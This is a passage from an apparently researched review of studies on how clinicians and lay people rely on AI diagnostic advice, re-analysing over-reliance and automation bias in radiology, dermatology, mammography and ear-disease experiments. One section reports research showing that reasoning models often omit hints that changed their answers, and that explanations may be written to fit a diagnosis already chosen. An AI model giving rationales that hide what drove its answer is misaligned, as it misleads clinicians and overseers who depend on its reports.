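| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Reasoning protected doctors from wrong advice no better than the bare diagnosis did. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, doctors followed the advice in 30.4% of cases with reasoning and 30.6% with the bare diagnosis. When the bare diagnosis was wrong but the few words supporting it were right, doctors followed it in only 25.0% of cases.

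The advantage must have come from somewhere else, and the published percentages are precise enough to show where. In the reasoning group, 23 doctors each saw 16 cases in which the AI was right, and the percentages fit 340 acceptances of its advice out of 368. In the bare-diagnosis group, 24 doctors each saw 15 such cases, and the percentages fit 320 acceptances out of 360.

Those acceptances made up 73.9% of all diagnoses in the group that saw the AI's reasoning and 66.7% in the group that saw only its diagnosis. This 7.2-point difference accounts for the whole advantage of showing the reasoning, so the cases in which the AI was wrong added nothing to it.

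Up to 4.4 of those 7.2 points could come from the AI being right in one more case out of 20. The remaining 2.8 come from doctors accepting correct advice more often, 92.4% of the time when the AI gave its reasoning and 88.9% when it gave only a diagnosis. Reasoning may therefore have reduced under-reliance, which would benefit patients in a different way from the one the researchers describe.

The row for right diagnoses with wrong explanations also suggests that doctors weren't checking the steps. Doctors shown the reasoning accepted 94.0% of these diagnoses, slightly more than when the explanation was right, whereas acceptance in the other two groups fell when the explanation was wrong. Some doctors shown the reasoning may have noticed the faulty steps and still recognised the diagnosis as correct.

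In a press release about the study, the hospital LMU Klinikum (2026) states that short answers and lists without elaboration can lead to misplaced confidence in the AI. The results support this for lists, where doctors matched a wrong first item in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases, but not for short answers.

Even the result for lists should be interpreted cautiously. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a doctor who sees five named options is less likely to think of a sixth. But the list's first item was wrong in seven cases, compared with four for the reasoning, and the extra errors may have been more tempting. In the published example, the patient has a melanoma of the eye that has spread. The list begins with "metastatic carcinoma", a less specific answer that a doctor could easily give too. A match with the AI's wrong answer also does not prove that the doctor followed it, because the doctor might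 have made the same mistake unaided.

### Two attempts to allow for the AI's accuracy

Spitzer and colleagues recognised that the AI's accuracy differed by format and tried to correct for it in two ways. First, they kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Doctors then scored 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, against 77.6% without AI. Reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

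The researchers point out that this restriction removes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. It also leaves very little data. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and the scores are so high that the AI was probably right in all of them. The comparison can therefore show that format matters little when the advice is good, but not whether reasoning helps doctors notice bad advice.

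The second method was a regression that used all 20 cases and adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a right answer were still higher with reasoning, at about 1.7 times the odds with the bare diagnosis (a log-odds coefficient of 0.504, with an interval from 0.094 to 0.914) and about 2.8 times the odds with the list.

The regression is the better evidence that the format had some effect beyond the AI's accuracy. But its coefficient averages the format's effect over right and wrong advice, so a format that makes doctors accept more right diagnoses will look beneficial even if they catch no more errors. The counts above show that pattern. The adjustment for accuracy also treats all wrong diagnoses alike, although the AI failed on different cases in different formats.

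A third analysis adjusted for the length of the AI's output, the time doctors took and the length of their answers. The advantage of reasoning over the bare diagnosis then shrank from 7.2 to 2.5 points. This drop is hard to interpret because the formats differ partly in length, and reasoning may help by getting doctors to spend more time. Still, doctors may have gained from a longer text or a longer look at the case, whatever the reasoning steps contained.

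### Why written reasoning may not be what produced the diagnosis

In the system that Kayser and colleagues tested, a classifier first chose a finding from the image. A text generator then received the image features and that finding, and wrote a sentence to go with it. A doctor may assume that such a sentence describes the steps the model followed to its diagnosis, but it could not, because the finding had already been chosen. The generator was trained on sentences from real radiology reports, in which radiologists support findings they believe are there. Given a wrong finding, it would tend to write what a radiologist would write if the finding were right.

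Language models such as GPT-4 produce text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on what came before. Their reasoning can therefore influence the answer only if it comes first, since anything written afterwards can only justify an answer already given.

In the second experiment, researchers prompted GPT-4 to diagnose the patient and explain step by step. In the published example, the woman with eye melanoma, GPT-4 gives the diagnosis first, then lists six supporting points. The one headed "Pathological Confirmation" mentions only that surgeons removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue, and the case description gives no laboratory result. The short answer for the same patient describes the findings first and names the diagnosis last.

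Spitzer and colleagues describe the reasoning in one passage as a rationale that leads to the diagnosis, and in another as an explanation that matches a given diagnosis. They offer this as the reason no wrong diagnosis in that group came with a right explanation. The second description is worrying for a doctor looking for errors, because a text written to fit the diagnosis will also fit a wrong one. In discussing limitations, they also acknowledge that explanations can be unfaithful to a model's decision and then offer little help in verifying its reasoning.

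Newer models usually write out their reasoning before they give an answer, but that reasoning may not reflect how they reached it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two such models on multiple-choice questions that were not specifically medical. They asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. It was mentioned in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

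A medical equivalent would be a referral note with the words "suspected pneumonia". A model might diagnose pneumonia because of the note but cite only the X-ray in its rationale. A doctor reading the rationale would think the X-ray had independently confirmed the suspicion.

A written explanation can be useful even if it doesn't accurately reflect how the model reached its diagnosis. If the text mentions masses in the liver, a radiologist can look for them on the scan. This can expose a false statement about the patient, but not a hidden shortcut in the model. For example, a text generator could write an ordinary account of pneumonia for the age-detecting model that reported pneumonia in patients over 80.

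### What separates the two experiments

The two experiments' results conflict less than their conclusions. In both, readers of written explanations tended to accept correct advice even when the explanation was poor. Neither experiment found that text alone helped readers reject incorrect advice. The radiologists in the second experiment did better overall because the AI was right in 80% of their cases and they accepted nearly all of its correct answers.

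The choice of comparison explains part of the remaining disagreement. Kayser and colleagues found the clearest over-reliance when they compared text with heat maps, or with text and heat maps together. Spitzer and colleagues did not test heat maps, and the diagnosis they showed without an explanation already included a little text. Kayser and colleagues also kept the advice the same in every set-up, so their experiment is the stronger test of what an explanation adds. Only Spitzer and colleagues included an unaided group, which makes their experiment the better test of whether AI support is useful at all.

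The experiments also differed in their readers and tasks. Students and non-specialists had to decide whether a film showed a finding the AI had already named, and they could agree by choosing "maybe present". The AI's explanation described the image, the part of the case they were least able to check. The radiologists had to make their own diagnosis, often of a rare condition. The AI could suggest a diagnosis they had not considered, and much of its reasoning restated the patient history, which they could read for themselves.

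A newer experiment supports the idea that readers' expertise matters. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers evaluate 100 chest imaging cases with advice from GPT-5 or the older GPT-4o. Better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54).

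In one of these cases, the patient had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, and the AI wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. The researchers did not assign rationale quality at random, so persuasive rationales may have accompanied errors that were already more plausible. To separate the effect of the rationale from the plausibility of the error, an experiment would have to show specialists and non-specialists the same wrong diagnoses, some with reasoning and some without.

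## Skin disease explanations shown to lay people, medical students and primary care physicians

Researchers can test whether expertise protects people from a persuasive explanation by showing experts and novices the same wrong advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which used photographs of skin disease. Primary care physicians and medical students did the same diagnostic task with the same AI, while lay people took an easier test. The researchers concluded that lay people followed the AI whether it was right or wrong, and that experienced physicians resisted its mistakes. The evidence about lay people is good, but the evidence about physicians is much weaker because they diagnosed so few images correctly on their own that wrong advice could hardly lower their scores.

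The experiment ran in 2024 and appeared as a preprint in December 2025. *Nature Medicine* published it on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an announcement from the lead author's university department. The preprint gives the detailed results, which match the two figures Xu quotes in the announcement: a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21% for lay people.

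### Two tasks, four displays and two orders

The 623 lay people first had a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person then looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed melanoma or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Half the photographs showed melanoma, and the AI was right on ten of the 12 for every participant.

The 153 primary care physicians had an average of six years' experience. They had to name the disease from a photograph, without a patient history, and could type up to three diagnoses in order of preference. Most images showed atopic dermatitis (eczema), Lyme disease, the rash pityriasis rosea or a skin lymphoma. The 320 medical students did the same task.

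The researchers selected images so that the AI would be right in about 79% of the physicians' cases. This made it much more reliable than in ordinary testing, where its accuracy averaged 48% across the four main diseases.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. The simplest showed the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, and served as the advice-only arm. Each of the others provided a heat map, three similar past images or a written explanation.

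GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, wrote the explanations. As in the system that Kayser and colleagues tested, a separate classifier had already chosen the diagnosis, and GPT-4V only listed reasons for it. The similar images all came from patients with the disease that the AI had predicted, so neither the explanations nor the images could show participants evidence against the AI's diagnosis.

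The researchers also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Human-first participants gave an unaided answer, saw the output and then answered again. AI-first participants saw the photograph and the output together, answered, and then reconsidered with the output hidden. Both groups therefore made two decisions, so extra thinking time could not explain a difference between them.

### What each display did to lay people's accuracy

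Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% unaided to 75.8% with AI. Nearly all of the improvement came from ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which is well within chance. The AI reduced false alarms but did not help people recognise cancer, and missing a cancer is the more dangerous mistake. Participants would have scored higher by always copying the AI, which was right on 83.3% of the images.

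| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

*Change in lay people's accuracy after seeing the AI, in percentage points*

The displays rank in the same order in every column. Those that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they simply made people more likely to agree with it.

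Written explanations had the best overall result only because right advice was five times as common as wrong advice. Per person, they added about 1.3 correct answers across the ten images with right advice and removed about 0.4 across the two with wrong advice. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was right half the time, their accuracy would have fallen by 3.9 points with written explanations and by 3.0 points with the diagnosis alone.

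The differences between displays are less certain than they appear in the table. Accuracy with written explanations did not differ significantly from accuracy with the bare diagnosis, whether the AI was right or wrong. But the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was larger with written explanations (34.5 points) than with the bare diagnosis (23.2 points), a difference of 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6). Written explanations therefore probably increased reliance on the AI, but the size of the increase is unclear.

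Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When correct advice came with a poor explanation, lay people gained roughly 9 to 12 points more from text than from similar images or heat maps. Kayser and colleagues saw the same tendency in chest X-ray readers, who agreed with text explanations regardless of their quality.

GPT-4V rarely described signs that were not in the photograph. More often, it cited real but ambiguous features as if they were clear. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by noting that the mole's two halves did not match. A lay person who checked this against the picture would have found it true and might have trusted the diagnosis more. Checking an explanation's facts does not help much when they fit both the right and the wrong diagnosis.

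Lay people's confidence also matched their accuracy less closely when wrong advice came with a written explanation. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4V's explanations may have had an unusually confident tone because the prompt told it to be brief and to list only criteria it was certain of. A newer model whose explanations included uncertainty might have a different effect.

### Physicians left many right answers out of first place

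Without AI, the physicians put the correct disease first in 11.5% of cases and included it among their three diagnoses in 16.1%. With AI, they put it first in about 33% of cases, an increase of 21.5 percentage points, and included it among the three in about 60%, an increase of 43.5 points.

| Display | Gain in first-choice accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Gain with all three diagnoses counted |
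|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +25.8 | 16.8 to 34.9 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | 12.7 to 30.5 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | 11.2 to 30.7 | +43.8 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | 9.0 to 26.4 | +36.9 |

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that clinicians did best with only the model's prediction. This is true of the average results for first-choice diagnoses, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Physicians given written explanations gained 8.1 points less than those given the diagnosis alone, with an interval from 20.7 points less to 4.4 points more. When all three diagnoses count, heat maps have the highest average. The safest reading is that every display helped and that none of the explanations clearly improved on the diagnosis alone.

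These gains fall far short of what the AI offered. A physician who always entered the AI's diagnosis first would have scored about 80%. The physicians scored 33%, so they put the right disease first in at most about four out of ten cases in which the AI had named it. Many apparently listed the AI's suggestion second or third, below their own. By comparison, the radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues accepted about nine out of ten correct diagnoses.

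This matters for the claim that physicians resisted the AI's errors, because someone who usually keeps the AI's suggestion out of first place will do so whether the suggestion is right or wrong. Such general caution is not appropriate reliance, and it deprives patients of many correct diagnoses.

### Written explanations and physicians' confidence

Written explanations may have helped physicians judge how likely their own answers were to be right. Without AI, physicians' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49, and it was still higher than with the other displays when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder about their answers, but they did not measure this directly.

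This could be a benefit, because doctors whose confidence matches their accuracy know when to refer a patient or order a test. But the correlation and its p-value are consistent with a sample of only about 26, which suggests that each physician contributed one data point. If so, the result shows that more confident physicians tended to be more accurate, but not that individual physicians knew which of their own diagnoses to doubt. A few physicians could also have produced much of the change.

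### Why a low starting score hides over-reliance

When the AI was wrong, physicians' first-choice accuracy changed by 0 to 2.1 points, depending on the display. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that physicians relied on their own training. Zewe goes further and writes that clinicians caught the AI's errors.

Wrong advice can only lower accuracy by making someone abandon a right answer, and these physicians had very few right answers. Each saw an average of 2.5 images with wrong advice. If their unaided accuracy on those images was the usual 11.5%, only about one in every three or four physicians had a correct answer to lose. Lay people started at about 70% accuracy, so wrong advice could lower their scores much more.

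With written explanations, wrong advice lowered lay people's accuracy by 21.1 points from about 70%, a loss of roughly 30% of their correct answers. If physicians had lost the same share, their accuracy would have fallen from 11.5% to about 8%, a drop too small for the experiment to detect reliably. When the researchers compared written explanations with the bare diagnosis under wrong advice, the interval for physicians ran from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better. The results are therefore compatible both with physicians resisting every error and with physicians being misled as easily as lay people.

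In the other cases, about 88%, the physician was wrong before seeing the AI's suggestion. Suppose a physician diagnoses a lymphoma as psoriasis, then changes the answer to eczema because the AI suggests it. The physician has adopted the AI's mistake, but the accuracy score is zero both times. To detect over-reliance in these cases, researchers would have to count how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis, much as Spitzer and colleagues recorded when radiologists' answers matched the AI's.

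The researchers' other measure has a similar weakness. They call participants deferential if all their correct answers were on images where the AI was also correct. The label is meant to identify people who always follow the AI, but it also applies to people who did not know the answers. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of missing every image with wrong advice, and would then count as deferential. For a lay person with 70% accuracy, the chance is about 9%. The measure is reasonable for the melanoma task but is weak evidence of how any physician behaved in the harder one.

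### What the medical students add

Lay people and physicians differed in both expertise and task. Whatever their training, someone choosing between melanoma and mole can be persuaded to abandon a correct answer more easily than someone who has no idea what a rash is. The medical students did the same task as the physicians, so comparing those two groups removes the difference in task difficulty.

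After adjustment for age, experience and other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease. Xu and colleagues infer that medical knowledge makes people use AI more carefully.

That may be so, but knowledge also affects the measure directly. Someone who recognises more diseases will get more images right when the AI is wrong, and one such answer is enough to avoid being classed as deferential. Physicians could therefore look less deferential than students without checking the AI's advice any more carefully. The comparison supports the conclusion that people with more dermatological knowledge are more likely to answer correctly when the AI is wrong, but it doesn't show whether they were better at judging the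 explanation.

In the preprint's model, physicians' resilience did not rise steadily with clinical experience, although Columbia DBMI states that it rose directly with experience. Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, the deferential share was 16.4 percentage points lower among those with 10 to 20 years. It was only 3.1 percentage points lower among those with more than 20 years, and chance could explain that smaller difference. Performance on a few short reasoning puzzles was a more consistent predictor, with each extra point scored associated with a deferential share 4.4 percentage points lower.

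### The most deferential participants were the weakest unaided

Deferential lay people averaged 65.8% before they saw the AI, compared with 72.5% for the rest. With AI, the gap nearly closed because the deferential group improved more. Among physicians, the deferential group's adjusted first-choice accuracy started 19.4 points lower.

Xu has called the implication a dilemma, because the people who could benefit most from AI are often the ones it is most likely to mislead. This is plausible, since a person with little skill has good reason to defer to an AI that is right 80% of the time and little means of noticing when it is wrong. But part of the pattern follows from how the deferential group is defined. Stronger participants are more likely to answer correctly on the images where the AI is wrong, which removes them from that group. For physicians, who gave so few right answers overall,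 this could account for much of the gap.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

People who see an answer before forming their own may stay close to it, which is known as anchoring. They may also look at the photograph differently. Someone who has just read "irregular border" will look for irregularity and may miss features that suggest an ordinary mole. A clinician who has already written down a diagnosis can at least compare it with the AI's.

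Final accuracy was almost the same whether people answered before seeing the AI or saw it first. Lay people who answered first scored 0.5 points higher than those who saw the AI first, and physicians who answered first scored 2.0 points lower. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

Among physicians with written explanations, the deferential share was 19 points higher when the AI came first. Columbia DBMI presents this as evidence that even experienced clinicians defer noticeably more in that order. However, the 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of display and order, an average of 19 in each, so the difference amounts to about four people. After adjustment for physicians' characteristics, the difference shrank to 12.1 points, with an interval from 4.4 points lower to 28.6 points higher. Physicians who saw only the diagnosis showed no order effect.

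Lack of knowledge is less of a problem for this comparison than for the one with students, because random assignment should have made the physicians in the two orders equally knowledgeable. The weakness here is the small number of physicians. The lay groups were larger, and their results point the same way. For each of the four displays, the share of deferential participants was seven to ten points higher in the AI-first order, although none of these differences was significant by itself.

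If seeing the AI's answer first does increase deference, final accuracy can still be equal because the gains and losses from extra agreement can cancel out, as they did for Doctors A and B in the worked example. The order would then change which patients are misdiagnosed, but not how many.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. They found only weak evidence for this but no sign that it lowers accuracy, so the main drawback is the time it takes the clinician. Researchers have also tested the effect of order in written cases, where the clinician has a full history to reason from.

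### Earlier experiments with skin images

Dermatology was one of the first specialties to test doctors and AI together on a large scale. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski et al., 2024) cites a 2020 experiment by Tschandl and colleagues in which clinicians with AI were more accurate than either clinicians or AI alone. This result, known as complementarity, has been hard to reproduce in most later work. A 2026 commentary, *Man, Machine, or Both?*, adds that less experienced clinicians gained the most in that experiment, but cautions that reader studies use selected, cropped images of lesions with a confirmed diagnosis, whereas clinics see unselected cases.

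The low scores of Xu's physicians are normal for diagnosis from a photograph. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians from 39 countries for *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. Without AI assistance, dermatologists ranked the right disease first in 27% of cases and primary care physicians in 14%. Replacing generalists with specialists would therefore reduce the problem of low baseline accuracy in this type of task but not remove it.

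Groh and colleagues compared a real model that was right 47% of the time with a simulated one that was right 84% of the time, which they made by correcting many of the real model's mistakes. AI support raised the accuracy of both groups of doctors by more than a third, but it widened the gap between primary care physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin. In the later experiment by Xu and colleagues, that gap narrowed from 4.6 to 2.9 percentage points with AI, though neither figure differs significantly from zero. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to the quality of the advice, because the gap in the earlier one had widened with the weaker model.

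Scores start higher in melanoma experiments, so wrong advice has more room to lower them noticeably. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that explains its diagnosis using the signs dermatologists look for. Compared with AI advice alone, these explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, but neither increase is evidence that they made better decisions.

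A follow-up with eye tracking, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find a difference in accuracy. The 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with the AI's advice alone and 82.7% when it came with explanations. This is some of the better evidence that explanations can help specialists, although only 34 of the dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 did not change. The averages also combine cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

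Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, tested a newer model, PanDerm, which displayed its probabilities for seven types of skin lesion. With its help, the 41 clinicians improved from 69% to 80%. Those with low competence gained 17%, those with medium competence 12% and the most competent 6%. PanDerm alone scored 81%, so the clinicians using it did not measurably improve on the model's own score.

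## How junior and senior clinicians respond to wrong AI advice

Over-reliance is easier to see in tasks that clinicians usually get right than in the skin disease task, where physicians scored low even without AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The category determines whether the patient returns to routine screening or has further imaging or a biopsy.

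The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as coming from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
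| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists got between two and three right on average, and very experienced ones got between five and six. The very experienced radiologists made about three fewer errors each, but still got more than six wrong. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which sends healthy women for further tests.

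The radiologists saw an AI suggestion in all of these readings, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done alone. If the 12 mammograms were harder than the rest, the radiologists would have got some of them wrong anyway.

### Why planted errors may not predict errors in practice

Errors that researchers plant in a study may be easier or harder to catch than those a real model makes. Some of a real model's errors occur on ambiguous images that radiologists also find difficult, and others are absurd enough for a radiologist to dismiss at once.

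The error rate was also unrealistic, because a hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong on 30% of images. Radiologists in a hospital would also learn about many of the mistakes from biopsies and later scans, which could make them more sceptical than the participants were. But a model that rarely erred could make them less watchful, so the experiment may overstate or understate over-reliance in practice.

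Results from actual screening are more favourable. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.0 when they did not, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. A good model can improve the overall result even if radiologists follow some of its mistakes. Sánchez judges that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies, which cannot establish how large or lasting the harm is.

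Experience may also help less when a model misses a cancer than when it raises a false alarm, because skill in interpreting a suspicious area is little use if the reader hardly looks at it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, was 71% normally but 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. With the wrong advice, they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

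### Knowledge, readiness to disagree and choice of cases

Senior clinicians could do better under wrong advice because they know more and start with more right answers. They could be more willing to disagree with the AI, which protects their right answers but also makes them reject good corrections. Or they could be better at judging when to disagree. Only this last ability is appropriate reliance, and researchers cannot distinguish it from the other two explanations by measuring only how much accuracy falls under wrong advice.

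*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study of brain scans, nearly removes the difference in knowledge. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) with and without AI. The table covers scans on which the AI raised a false alarm.

| Readers | Rated unremarkable without AI | Rated unremarkable with a false alarm |
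|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The false alarms swayed the inexperienced readers but had no visible effect on the very experienced ones. Differences in knowledge probably don't explain this, because the three groups did almost equally well without AI. But with only nine readers, one or two unusually cautious people could account for much of the pattern. False alarms alone also cannot show whether the experienced readers would have ignored a correct warning.

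Responses to wrong AI advice may differ with experience even during specialist training. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents on breast images with risk estimates, some deliberately wrong, in a format generated by ChatGPT-4 Turbo, an older model. Overall, residents chose the right management in 84.0% of cases with right estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. Early-stage residents were much less accurate when the estimate was wrong, while advanced residents were about as accurate either way.

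### Overriding a model that is right 95% of the time

A study of middle ear disease lets us examine knowledge, readiness to disagree with the AI and choice of cases separately. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), three otology professors, five senior residents and five junior residents diagnosed 100 images of the ear. Three months later they diagnosed the same images again, this time with the AI's answers but no explanations.

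For the main diagnosis, the clinicians had to choose between chronic infection with a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. The AI scored 95% on this task. The clinicians' first answers differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they then accepted its answer in 79.2% of those. Their final diagnosis was right 95.9% of the time when they accepted the AI's answer and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it.

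| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accepted the AI's answer after disagreeing | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Right after rejecting the AI's answer | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 11 of 15 | 14–17 of 25 | 8–10 of 25 |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

The article does not report the fourth row, but it follows from the article's counts. The AI scored 95% on 100 images, so it was wrong on five, and the three professors together had 15 chances to contradict it correctly. For the residents, the published figures are only enough to calculate a range.

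The professors knew the most and disagreed with the AI most often. Senior residents disagreed least often, but when they did, they were right slightly more often than the professors. Junior residents rejected the AI's answer somewhat more often than senior residents, and five out of six of their rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis. A junior doctor who often overrides the AI is therefore not necessarily showing good judgement.

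The groups' rates of successful rejection differed partly because some groups more often had a right answer to defend. In 12 or 13 of the professors' 76 disagreements with the AI, the professor was right and the AI was wrong, so professors who kept their own answers at random would have been right about one time in six. Senior residents doing the same would have been right at most one time in ten, yet almost half of their actual rejections succeeded, which suggests that they were the best at choosing when to reject the AI's advice.

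In Yi and colleagues' study, professors changed 15 right diagnoses to wrong ones, which looks more like ordinary inconsistency between two readings than over-reliance on the AI. In at least 13 of the 15 changes, the professor had first given the same right answer as the AI, then gave a wrong one three months later. Only two of the answers that professors accepted from the AI were wrong. Yi and colleagues suggest that the AI sometimes misled even the professors, but their own counts do not support this.

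The fixed order is another weakness, because the clinicians may have improved during the three months. The researchers also excluded images on which their two expert labellers disagreed, which probably made both the AI and the clinicians look more accurate. All the evidence about wrong advice comes from five images.

### When experts reject good corrections

The professors' readiness to disagree hurt their performance. They accepted about 78% of the AI's good corrections, compared with at least 90% for senior residents, and their final scores were about four points lower. This is under-reliance, but with only three professors, it may reflect individual habits more than seniority.

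*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) also reported under-reliance among experts, in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In the study, 22 doctors watched endoscopy videos and decided whether each showed early cancer or precancerous change. The AI marked suspicious areas with a coloured overlay. The percentages below come from the published counts of 1,034 decisions, each made without AI and then with it.

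| | 18 non-experts | 4 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 68% | 71% |
| Good corrections accepted | 38% (70 of 183) | 28% (16 of 57) |
| Right answers kept against wrong advice | 71% (37 of 52) | 72% (13 of 18) |
| Right with AI | 75% | 74% |

The AI was right in 85% of these cases, so both groups could have gained much more from its advice. The experts were no better at resisting wrong advice. They accepted fewer good corrections, but there were only 57 opportunities among four people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

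Roser and colleagues use a different comparison to argue that experts show more "algorithm aversion" than non-experts. When the AI was right, experts changed their answers 21 times, and 5 of those changes were from right to wrong. Non-experts made 76 changes, 6 of them from right to wrong. The difference is statistically significant, but it depends on five decisions by experts. Across all cases in which the AI was right, both groups' final answers were wrong about 19% of the time.

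In interviews, doctors often could not say why they had disregarded the AI, beyond a sense that it "did not feel right". Experts were more confident than non-experts whether or not the AI was right, so their confidence did not reliably indicate that they had found a reason to override it.

### Do experienced clinicians keep more of their right answers?

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), a Swedish study of ear infections, tested a much larger group of 259 medical students, general practitioners and doctors training for general practice. They made diagnoses from 21 photographs of children's eardrums unaided, then saw the photographs again with made-up AI probabilities. These favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

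| Clinical experience | Right before wrong advice | Right after wrong advice | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | About 42% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | About 45% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | About 48% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | About 53% |

When the AI's suggestions were wrong, the most experienced physicians' accuracy fell by 20 points, more than any other group's, yet the article states that wrong suggestions did not mislead them. This claim appears to rest on an automation bias score of 0.9, which is the number of right answers participants gave up divided by the number they kept. A score below 1 means only that they kept more right answers than they gave up, and at 0.9 they gave up almost half.

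The most experienced physicians gave the most correct answers before seeing the AI's advice, and they kept a modestly larger share of those answers than students did when the advice was wrong. They also benefited from good advice, as accuracy rose by 14 to 17 points in every group when the AI was right. However, the three photographs with wrong advice were harder than the others, and so few images are weak evidence of how clinicians respond to other AI errors.

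According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has suggested that showing the probability of each AI output could reduce over-reliance. Participants in the Swedish study saw probabilities and still gave up more than half of their right answers when the AI was wrong. But those probabilities were invented, so the study did not test how clinicians would respond to ones that reliably reflected the AI's uncertainty.

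Qualified radiographers changed their minds less often than students but gained at least as much from correct advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested 54 students and 40 radiographers on X-rays of the arm and hand. The model was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. After seeing its diagnosis, students said they changed their minds 32.7% of the time and radiographers 19.3%.

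| | Students | Radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: before and after all AI feedback | 44.3% to 57.3% | 50.5% to 65.2% |
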